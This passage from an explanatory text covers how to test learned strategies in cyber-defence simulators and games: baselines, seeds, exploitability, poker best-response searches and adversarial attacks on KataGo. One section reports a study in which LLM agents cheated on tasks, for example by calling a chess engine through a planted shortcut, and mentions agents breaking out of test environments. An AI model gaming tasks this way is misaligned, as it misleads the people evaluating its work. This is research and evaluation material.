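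Another assumption to change is the difficulty of the simulated task. McFadden and colleagues tested SQIRL, a program that learns to write SQL injections, which are database commands that an attacker inserts into a website's input. They trained one version on a mixture of websites with and without filters against such input, and another only on websites without them. On unfiltered sites, both versions found about 89 percent of the vulnerabilities. On filtered sites, the version trained on the mixture found 41 percent and the other found 30 percent. Testing only on unfiltered sites would have overstated what both versions could do and missed the difference between them.

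A simulator may also give the defender information that no real monitoring tool could provide, such as a bit that always shows correctly whether an intruder controls a machine. Specialists at the workshop behind Hicks and colleagues' paper called such information "magic" observations. The investigator can remove the bit or make it unreliable, then check whether the strategy still works.

The most convincing test is to run the strategy somewhere more realistic, such as an emulated network that runs real software on virtual machines. Hicks and colleagues cite NASimEmu, a training environment whose simulator and emulator share an interface, so researchers can check one against the other. If a strategy works only in the simulator, it probably depends on an artefact. Changing the attacker's behaviour can lower scores sharply, as the switch from B-line to Meander did.

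### Compare with random actions

A trained policy can look impressive because the actions available to it are powerful. McFadden and colleagues demonstrate this with AutoRobust, an environment for disguising malware. The agent receives a report of what a malicious program does, such as the files it opens and the commands it runs. It then edits or adds entries in the report until a detector classifies the program as harmless.

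The researchers trained some policies with access to the detector's internal state and others without it. They also tested policies that picked edits at random, and ran each kind 20 times. The random policies did well, so a large part of the performance came from the human-designed list of edits. The trained policies could do better, but access to the detector's internal state did not guarantee an improvement.

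The same comparison takes little effort in network defence. If a trained defender stops 80 percent of attacks and a defender that restores machines at random stops 70 percent, training has added only 10 percentage points. A very simple rule is worth trying too. In the version of Yawning Titan where the attacker moves first, restoring the entry machine at every step would match the best trained policies.

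A system can still be useful if a random baseline performs well, but the investigator should credit the action list and ask whether a simpler program could use it just as well.

### Repeat the training with new seeds

Training involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different policies. On Yawning Titan's 50-machine network with a random turn order, Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders with the reward that did best overall. The attacker held an average of 18.04 machines against these defenders, but only 0.94 against the best one. Publishing only the best run would therefore give the impression that the network was almost untouched, when on average the attacker held more than a third of it.

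An organisation installs one policy, so it can reasonably train 25 and choose the best, as long as it then tests that policy on new episodes. But the best run is weak evidence of what the next round of training will produce, and a defender for a changing network may need retraining often.

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs and preferably 20 or 50. Even 20 can leave a lot of uncertainty. When they retrained Link, a program that looks for a different kind of website vulnerability, 20 times, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of vulnerabilities it found ran from 59.4 to 90.9 percent. Two methods could differ by ten percentage points in such a test without either being better. Repetition also takes a lot of computing time, and Bates and colleagues' experiments took about 1,478 processor days in total.

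### How often published research omits these checks

McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025 for 11 methodological pitfalls. The counts below include papers where a pitfall was only partly present.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy convergence | The paper doesn't show that the policy had settled before training stopped | 47 |
| Hyperparameter reporting | The paper omits training settings | 45 |
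| Variance analysis | The paper doesn't examine differences between training runs | 44 |
| Partial observability | The policy has no adequate way to handle hidden information | 40 |
| Task specification | Part of the task remains undefined | 39 |
| Non-stationarity | The simulator doesn't allow for attackers and networks that change | 36 |
| Gain attribution | The improvement may come from the task's design instead of learning | 33 |
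| Application motivation | The case for using reinforcement learning is missing or incomplete | 29 |
| Environment complexity | The simulator is too simple | 27 |
| Modelling correctness | The simulated task doesn't match the security problem | 23 |
| Underlying assumptions | The method needs something that is unavailable in practice | 19 |

Every paper had at least two of these problems. The average was 5.8 per paper when partial cases were counted as full ones, and about three when only full cases were counted.

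McFadden and colleagues started with 1,603 papers and kept only those that fitted their topic and either came from leading venues or had many citations, so the sample was not a collection of weak papers. Two reviewers judged each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases. The team did not publish results for individual papers, so a reader can't look up whether a particular defence has a particular fault.

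A paper that omits its training settings may still describe a sound strategy, although others can't easily confirm it. A simulator that doesn't match the security problem is a more serious flaw, because even a reproducible result may be irrelevant to that problem.

### How often current AI agents game a task

The policies discussed so far each learned one narrow task. AI agents built on large language models can read files, run programs and search for a shortcut while they work. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine such agents in September 2026 on ten kinds of task, including mathematics, software engineering and board games. Most tasks contained a planted clue to a dishonest shortcut. In the board games, the agent had to win at chess or Go from a favourable position, and a configuration file revealed how to reach a game engine that could choose the moves. Agents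 counted as cheating if they called the engine, but not if they only noticed the clue.

Overall cheating scores ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. In the board games, Claude Opus 5.5 never called the engine, GPT-6 Astra called it in 25 percent of games, and Grok 4.7 called it in all of them. A win by an agent that consulted an engine is poor evidence that the agent found a good strategy.

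These figures don't measure how often the agents cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers planted shortcuts and made honest success impossible in some tasks. In one, a checker rejected the correct number of jigsaw pieces, and in another, every valid drawing finished sixth. A low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the researchers planted.

The instructions also matter a great deal. Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier chess test that had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, a task they could not achieve through their own play. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90 percent of 20 games. When the researchers changed one sentence to ask about its ability against "other players", the rate fell to 15 percent. Across all ten kinds of task, adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4 to 2.8 percent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only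 from 74.9 to 58.9 percent.

Telling an agent not to take shortcuts is a weak safeguard, particularly since some agents have broken out of their test environments. It is safer to read the full log of what the agent did, remove any shortcut it used and run the test again.

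## Measuring how much a worst-case opponent can gain

A strategy can pass all these checks and still lose to an opponent who studies it. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, game theory gives an exact measure of how much such an opponent can gain.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Suppose a policy plays rock 50 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 25 percent each. It averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game against an opponent who always plays scissors, but 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 against one who always plays paper. The uniform policy, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 against both.

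| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

Someone who tested the first two policies only against scissors players would choose the rock-heavy one, even though it is the one that an opponent can beat.

As before, V(π, a) is the expected score of policy π against opponent a. The best response to π, written b(π), is the opponent for which V(π, a) is lowest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, π\* and a\*, such that neither side can gain by changing only its own:

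V(π, a\*) ≤ V(π\*, a\*) ≤ V(π\*, a) for every π and a

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same score, called the value of the game, v\*. It is the highest average score that a player can guarantee. Exploitability is the distance between this value and the policy's score against its best response:

exploitability of π = v\* − V(π, b(π))

The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so the exploitability of the rock-heavy policy is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. A policy with an exploitability of 0 averages at least v\* against any opponent, but it won't necessarily average more. For example, the uniform policy only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

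Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some learning algorithms can't achieve low exploitability in games like this one because they can't produce random policies. A network defender that always puts its decoy on the same machine is similarly exploitable.

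In many games one side has an advantage, so researchers let the policy play each side half the time. The values for the two sides then cancel, so researchers can calculate exploitability without knowing v\*. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) sets out this calculation. Some papers report the sum for both sides, called NashConv, and others report half that sum, so a reader comparing two papers may have to correct for a factor of two.

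### Exact calculation in small games

A linear program maximises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. For rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, and let g be the average score that the player can guarantee. The program chooses r, p, s and g to make g as large as possible, subject to:

- p − s ≥ g, in case the opponent plays rock
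- s − r ≥ g, in case the opponent plays paper
- r − p ≥ g, in case the opponent plays scissors
- r + p + s = 1, with none of them negative

The left sides of the first three constraints add up to 0, so g can't be more than 0. It reaches 0 only if r, p and s are equal, so the solution is the uniform policy. An opponent who mixes moves gets an average of the three cases, so checking the three single moves is enough. For a fixed policy, r, p and s are known, and the smallest of the three left sides is its worst-case score.

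Games with several moves and hidden information need a more compact linear program. A complete plan specifies an action for every situation the player can tell apart, and the number of plans soon becomes enormous. The sequence form instead uses one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves, so the linear program grows only with the size of the game tree.

Rudolph and colleagues used the sequence form to write fast, exact calculations of exploitability for five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has 6 to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, and each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. They used these calculations to evaluate about 7,000 training runs. None of the four more specialised methods they tested outperformed the three ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they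 led to higher rewards. Many researchers had believed that these ordinary methods fail in games with hidden information.

Four of the five games are similar, and longer training might have changed the ranking of the methods. But one of the specialised methods, which is proven to approach an equilibrium eventually, reached one in some runs of a game and not in others that differed only in their random seeds. A guarantee about a training method is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the policy it produces.

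### Local best response in poker

Calculating exactly how much a worst-case opponent can gain is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em, the game that Libratus played, is far larger, so researchers have to search for a good opponent instead of calculating the best one.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a simple search called local best response. The search has access to the strategy under test, but not to the cards held by the player using it. It starts by giving equal probability to every pair of cards that player might hold. After each of the player's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the strategy would take that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

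When its turn comes, it compares the expected winnings from each option, on the assumption that nobody will bet again. If there is nothing to call, a bet of size a is worth

f · pot + (1 − f) · [w · (pot + a) − (1 − w) · a]

where f is the chance that the opponent folds and w is the chance of winning if the opponent calls. With 100 chips in the pot, a bet of 100, a 40 percent chance of a fold and a 50 percent chance of winning after a call, the bet is worth 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 chips. If checking is worth 60, local best response bets.

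Lisý and Bowling ran it against four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. All four were exploitable for more than 3.18 big blinds a hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. In the 2016 competition, matches between the top three programs were all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. The least exploitable of the four lost to one of the others in that competition.

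Much of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical, a simplification that Libratus's precomputed strategy also used. The search still won heavily when it made only bets that the programs had planned for.

Local best response plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, but the bound can be very loose. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all in. Restricted to the same four actions, local best response lost 0.536 big blinds a hand against it, while a full best response, which they could calculate for this restricted game, won 0.09.

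Giving the search more options also sometimes made it worse. Against one of the competition programs, it won 0.62 big blinds a hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 5.06 when it had to check or call for the first two rounds. The less restricted version could also have checked or called in those rounds, but it bet too early because it looked only one action ahead. Running only that version would have missed almost 90 percent of the weakness that the restricted version found.

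### Opponents trained for the purpose

If the policy under test stays fixed, finding a best response becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the policy as part of the environment. Timbers and colleagues combined learning with search to train opponents for several games, and exploited a version of AlphaZero they had trained themselves. In poker, they compared their method with local best response on simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found 69 percent of the possible gain and local best response found 99 percent. Against a player who acts at random, the trained opponent found 99 percent and local best response 65 percent.

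Each method can miss weaknesses that another finds, so it makes sense to run several and report the largest gain. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) takes the best of three opponents produced by different methods, and *NashDreamer* (2026) takes the best of ten training runs. *NashDreamer* also checks for failed searches. An opponent could always copy the policy under test, so a best response must do at least as well as the policy does against itself. If the trained opponent does worse, the search has failed to find a best response, and its result is no evidence that the policy is safe. But passing the check doesn't show that the search was good enough, so the measured gain is still only a lower bound on what a worst-case opponent could gain. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, treats the winnings of its trained opponents the same way.

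A lower bound can still show that a policy is unreliable if it is high. Zihan Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, reports a test on the video game Street Fighter II. Ding took the top-rated policies from five multi-agent training methods, and the policy from which several of them had started, and trained a new opponent against each. The opponents won between 88 and 100 percent of the time, whereas a policy with no exploitable weakness would lose no more than half its matches. League training had produced the highest-rated policy after about 650 million steps, but its policy lost 94 percent of its matches. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

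Low bounds are harder to interpret. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) trained attackers against programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. One attacker won 90.1 percent of its games against the reigning champion, ByteRL, which plays without searching. Another, trained in the same way, won only 61.9 percent against a program that searches before each turn and roughly breaks even with ByteRL.

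Rubin concludes that programs with similar results in direct play can differ greatly in how well they resist attack. Direct play and the attacks didn't use identical settings, so the programs may have been less evenly matched during the attacks. The 28-point gap may also overstate the difference in exploitability, because a searching program could be harder for this particular attacker to learn against. Even so, the same attack achieves less against the program that searches.

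How hard it is to find a weakness also matters. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, since a best response beats each every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness. If the attacker has a month to practise under the threat model, a weakness that takes a week to find is a serious problem, while one that takes a thousand years may not be.

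### Strategies that look the same on every probe

In cyber gyms, even measuring how one attacker does against one defender can take many simulator runs. A common method keeps a pool of defenders and a pool of attackers, measures every pairing, finds an equilibrium between the pools and trains a new best response for each side. With 14 policies in each pool, there are 196 pairings to measure.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate only some of the pairings and predict the outcomes of the rest. To compare neural-network policies, their method can record what each policy does in a fixed set of test situations, called probes, and use that record as the policy's fingerprint. Policies with similar fingerprints get similar predictions.

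This shortcut can provably fail completely. Suppose the probes are 100 states of the office network, and two attacking policies act identically in all of them. One is harmless everywhere. The other takes over the factory server in a state outside the set, such as when the file server is being restored. Their fingerprints match, but the damage they do can differ by any amount. The proof requires only that behaviour on the probes doesn't determine behaviour elsewhere, which is normally true of a neural network with more possible inputs than probes.

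Lanier and colleagues then show that no fixed rule for choosing which pairings to simulate can solve the problem if it relies only on fingerprints and earlier results. For any such rule and any budget too small to simulate every pairing, there is a game in which the rule never simulates the dangerous attacker. The resulting defence looks sound but has a weakness that doesn't shrink as the budget grows.

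Choosing some pairings at random avoids this problem, because nobody can know in advance which ones will be left out. But a small random sample gives only modest protection. If one attacker in a pool of 14 is dangerous and only 10 of the 196 pairings can be simulated, choosing all 10 at random gives about a 53 percent chance of including that attacker at least once. The result is a worst case, and predictions can work well in practice. In one artificial game, the method simulated 5 percent of the pairings at each round and finished with an exploitability of 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.036 for simulating all of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

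Lanier and colleagues also provide a certificate, an upper limit on exploitability calculated from the simulations already done. The calculation assigns the maximum possible payoff to every untested alternative, then adds an allowance for random variation. With 30 policies on each side and random variation of a tenth of the payoff range, that allowance is about half the range after four runs per pairing. Reducing the allowance to a twentieth of the range takes about 512 runs per pairing. The certificate covers only the policies in the pools, so an attacker that nobody has trained or written can still do more damage than the limit.

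### Limiting the risk of exploiting an opponent

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it gives up most of the possible gain against a weak opponent. A best response captures that gain but creates a new weakness. The best response to the rock-heavy player is to play paper every time, which earns 0.25 a game until the opponent switches to scissors and wins every game. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can become highly exploitable when the model of the opponent is wrong.

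A player can instead limit exploitability to, say, 0.15 and look for the most profitable strategy within that limit. Playing paper in 15 percent of games and the uniform policy in the rest meets the limit and earns 0.0375 a game against the rock-heavy player. Adding the limit to the linear program and maximising profit gives a better strategy, which plays rock 33.3 percent of the time, paper 48.3 percent and scissors 18.3 percent. It earns 0.075 a game, twice as much, with the same exploitability of 0.15.

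Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, apply this idea to small card and dice games in four steps:

1. Count the opponent's actions, and accept that a habit differs from equilibrium play only when the statistical evidence is strong.
2. Build a cautious model of the opponent from the confirmed habits.
3. Solve a version of the game in which the opponent partly follows the model and is otherwise free to do anything.
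4. Calculate an exact best response to the resulting strategy, and use the strategy only if its exploitability, B, is within the limit.

The last step guarantees that no opponent can average more than its game value plus B against the finished strategy. In a zero-sum game the player's score is the opponent's with the sign reversed, so the player averages at least its own game value minus B. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model of the opponent, so a mistake in the model can reduce the player's profit but cannot push its average more than B below its game value.

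In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, the method with a limit of 0.15 earned 0.209 chips a hand from a set of 24 flawed opponents. Full best responses would have earned 1.169. A simpler method used the same model but switched at random between an equilibrium strategy and a best response. It earned slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04. Li and Huang also tested an opponent that played as if it were weak and then exploited the response. Their method lost 0.009 chips a hand to it, while the same system without a limit lost 1.25.

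They checked 36,000 hands across three games and found no violation of the guarantee. The limit applies to the average loss per hand, so a player with bad luck can lose more. Over 800 hands, the permitted loss adds up to 120 chips. Step 4 also needs an exact best response, so the method can't be used for no-limit poker or most network simulators. Gathering evidence is also slow. In a larger version of Leduc, the method confirmed weaknesses in none of 12 opponents after 800 hands and in 4 after 5,000.

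### Where exploitability no longer applies

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a particular score. Two players can change their strategies together at the third's expense, even if the third keeps to its equilibrium strategy. Ding observes that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as an optimal solution in general games of this kind. *Mean-Field Diffuser*, which deals with large groups of agents, measures how much one agent can gain by deviating while all the others keep to the same policy, so it doesn't measure how much attackers could gain by cooperating.

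Network defence is often not zero-sum. A defender loses points for restoring a laptop, but the attacker may gain nothing from that loss. For such games, Lanier and colleagues define exploitability as the most that either side could gain by changing its own strategy. A low figure means that the attacker has little to gain by switching, but it doesn't limit the harm to the defender if the attacker switches anyway. For example, a switch that raises the attacker's score by 0.01 might lower the defender's by 0.5. The defender's lowest score against any attacker in the threat model is still meaningful, although it may be too pessimistic if real attackers wouldn't lower their own scores to harm the defender.

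Finally, exploitability depends on which moves the game allows. The poker program that considered only four actions was exploitable for 0.09 big blinds a hand when its opponents had the same four. When Lisý and Bowling allowed other bet sizes, which are legal in real poker, local best response won 2.4 big blinds a hand from it. The program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as one of the sizes it considered. Likewise, a defence could have an exploitability of 0 in a simulated network where attackers can't steal passwords, and still fail against an attacker who steals one.

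## Training an opponent to beat the strategy: the case of Go

Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many to compute an exact best response, so researchers train an opponent to beat one particular program with legal moves. They call this opponent an adversarial policy, or adversary, and the program the victim. One adversary beat the strongest public Go program in more than 97 percent of games, even though most amateurs can beat the adversary.

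### Robots that win by falling over

The method first freezes the victim's policy, so that the adversary can learn to beat it through ordinary reinforcement learning. This assumption is realistic, since organisations that deploy safety-critical systems usually freeze a policy once they have tested it.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries to beat simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker. These victims had trained through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent as many, and had access only to the victim's actions, not to its network.

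In the running game, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47 percent of the time. The adversary stopped the runner 86 percent of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over even though the adversary never touched it.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's readings of its opponent's position with fixed, typical values, so that it could not see the opponent. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78 percent of games instead of 47. Against the adversary, however, it went from losing 86 percent of games to winning 99 percent. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. An odd posture alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1 percent of these games.

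The attack did not always work so well. In the sumo game, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack also performed poorly in a version with four-legged robots.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. When they repeated the attack, a new adversary won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner.

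### The attack on KataGo

The robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have been due to poor play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go in much the same way as AlphaZero. KataGo's search is measured in visits, which correspond to simulations in AlphaGo Zero's.

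AlphaGo Zero uses its own network to predict both players' moves, so an adversary that did the same would predict the replies of an opponent like itself. When it is the victim's turn in the search, Wang and colleagues' program instead draws a reply from the move probabilities given by the victim's network. Suppose a trap has only one escape. The search would rate the trap as a waste of moves if the opponent's chance of finding the escape were set at 90 percent, but would rate it highly if the victim's network gave the escape a probability of only 2 percent.

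This requires "gray-box" access, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights. The prediction is also imperfect because it leaves out the victim's search. Including that search would multiply the computation required by the number of visits the victim uses.

The adversary's network started with random weights and trained only on its own moves. It first played an early version of KataGo, then played later versions and faced deeper searches as its win rate rose.

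The first adversary was trained with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones. This looks like a technicality. When the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

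They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and the adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version at that setting. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unprotected version. At 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

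More search helps. The team's Go expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper searches set its traps further ahead. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it did not find a winning move even with a billion.

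### How the ring attack works

In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group, and removes it from the board, by occupying all its liberties. When two opposing groups surround each other, each player tries to capture the other's group first.

The adversary starts with a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and removes dozens of stones at once.

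In one game that the Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before the tenth move. Until move 189, it could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

In a forum post quoted in *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests that the network may have learned to judge a group by following its stones in every direction and adding up the liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so this method counts the same liberties more than once. Suppose the ring has 5 liberties and the wall around it has 8. The ring will lose the race, but counting its liberties twice gives 10 and makes it look safe. Wu says this explanation is an oversimplification. But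 such a shortcut would work in more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn anything better.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself causes the error. In one position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but left the best moves unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

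A Go novice on the team beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play against it online for a month, and it reached roughly a novice's ranking. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. These results show that the researchers had not simply found a more efficient way to train a stronger Go player.

### Did the attack depend on access to the network?

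The researchers could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, but a real attacker might not be able to. To see how much this mattered, they ran the adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while still using KataGo's network to predict their replies. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

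Human play provides stronger evidence. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the same plan without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The program was a customised KataGo, so it probably had much the same weakness. Leela Zero is a better test because it was a separate project, and the team's page *Human games* reports that Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against it at 4,096 visits.

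People can therefore use the attack without access, but access made a large difference to finding it. Wu had noticed years earlier that Go programs often misjudged looped groups, and people had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

A defender can make an exploit harder to find by keeping the network private and limiting how often outsiders can query it. This protection is weak if an attacker can buy a copy of the same product or practise on an open-source program with similar training. It may also end as soon as someone publishes the exploit.

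### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program instead of checking only the old attack.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 percent of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a ring attack was already under way. They later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues had similar success against the versions of December 2023 and May 2024, even though these had received more than twice as much of this training.

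They also trained an adversary from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to build rings. This adversary discovered the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary arranges the position so that the exchange brings one of its lost groups back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift.

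The gift attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, enough search for superhuman play, but it did much worse against deeper searches. Training it took 1,865 GPU-days, or about 19 days on 100 GPUs.

The second defence Tseng and colleagues tried was repeated adversarial training. For nine rounds, they alternated between training the victim against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play ordinary Go. With a moderate amount of search, it soon beat each adversary it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games.

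The ninth adversary still won 42 percent of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new adversary outside the nine rounds, using less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the victim. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Both adversaries used rings, with different shapes inside them. The differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the attack any harder for a human to stop.

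In KataGo's convolutional network, each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. A ring of stones can cover much of the board, so Wu and others suspected that this design contributed to the weakness. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which a layer can combine information from any part of the board. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

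The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against this program at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, again using rings.

The full version of the paper by Tseng and colleagues gives the training compute for each attack. The shares below include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attack started from. They also use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training compute, so the original attack comes to 10 percent instead of nearly 14.

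| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
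| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the vision transformer had relatively little training. Adapting the existing adversary to it took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer itself. The other attacks took little compute relative to their victims' training.

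### More recent networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In tests based on 24 games from Wang and colleagues, this design reduced the attack's probability of success from 70 to 24 percent. The result is encouraging, but the adversary in those games was playing against another program. The defense based on hand-made positions also worked very well against the old adversary until someone trained a new one.

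In 2026 KataGo switched to a transformer design for its strongest networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, and the announcement does not mention ring attacks. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for training examples to cover them all.

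### What causes the weakness

Wu originally attributed the weakness to both the convolutional design and the rarity of rings in the training data. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he said he was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right. The vision transformer experiment is evidence against the design being the main cause, because a program with no convolutional backbone lost to the same trick. The design may still contribute, since Ju and colleagues' mixed network did better than a purely convolutional one, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

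Tseng and colleagues think the likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that overrates rings plays an opponent that overrates them too, so neither is likely to attack one, and the error goes uncorrected. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network for full-size Go learned from a million human games, not from self-play, and the attack still had a 70 percent chance of success against it. Rings are rare in human games as well, so the shortage of examples probably matters more than whether they come from self-play.

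The victim in the nine-round experiment played many games against ring attacks and learned to beat each adversary, but small changes to the shape inside the ring defeated it again, so the shortage is not the whole explanation either. A person can usually learn the general idea from a few examples, but these networks seem to learn many separate cases, which leaves others for a new adversary to find.

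It is harder to say how far this applies to learned strategies in general. The robots, the gift attack and the trained opponents in Street Fighter II show that such weaknesses aren't confined to rings or even to Go. But the attacks on four-legged robots mostly failed, and almost all the victims learned through self-play or something close to it. Methods that aim directly for low exploitability, such as the one behind Libratus, might do better. The evidence supports presuming that a self-play policy has weaknesses of this kind until a serious search has failed to find them, but it doesn't show that every learned policy must have them.

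### What to conclude from an attack

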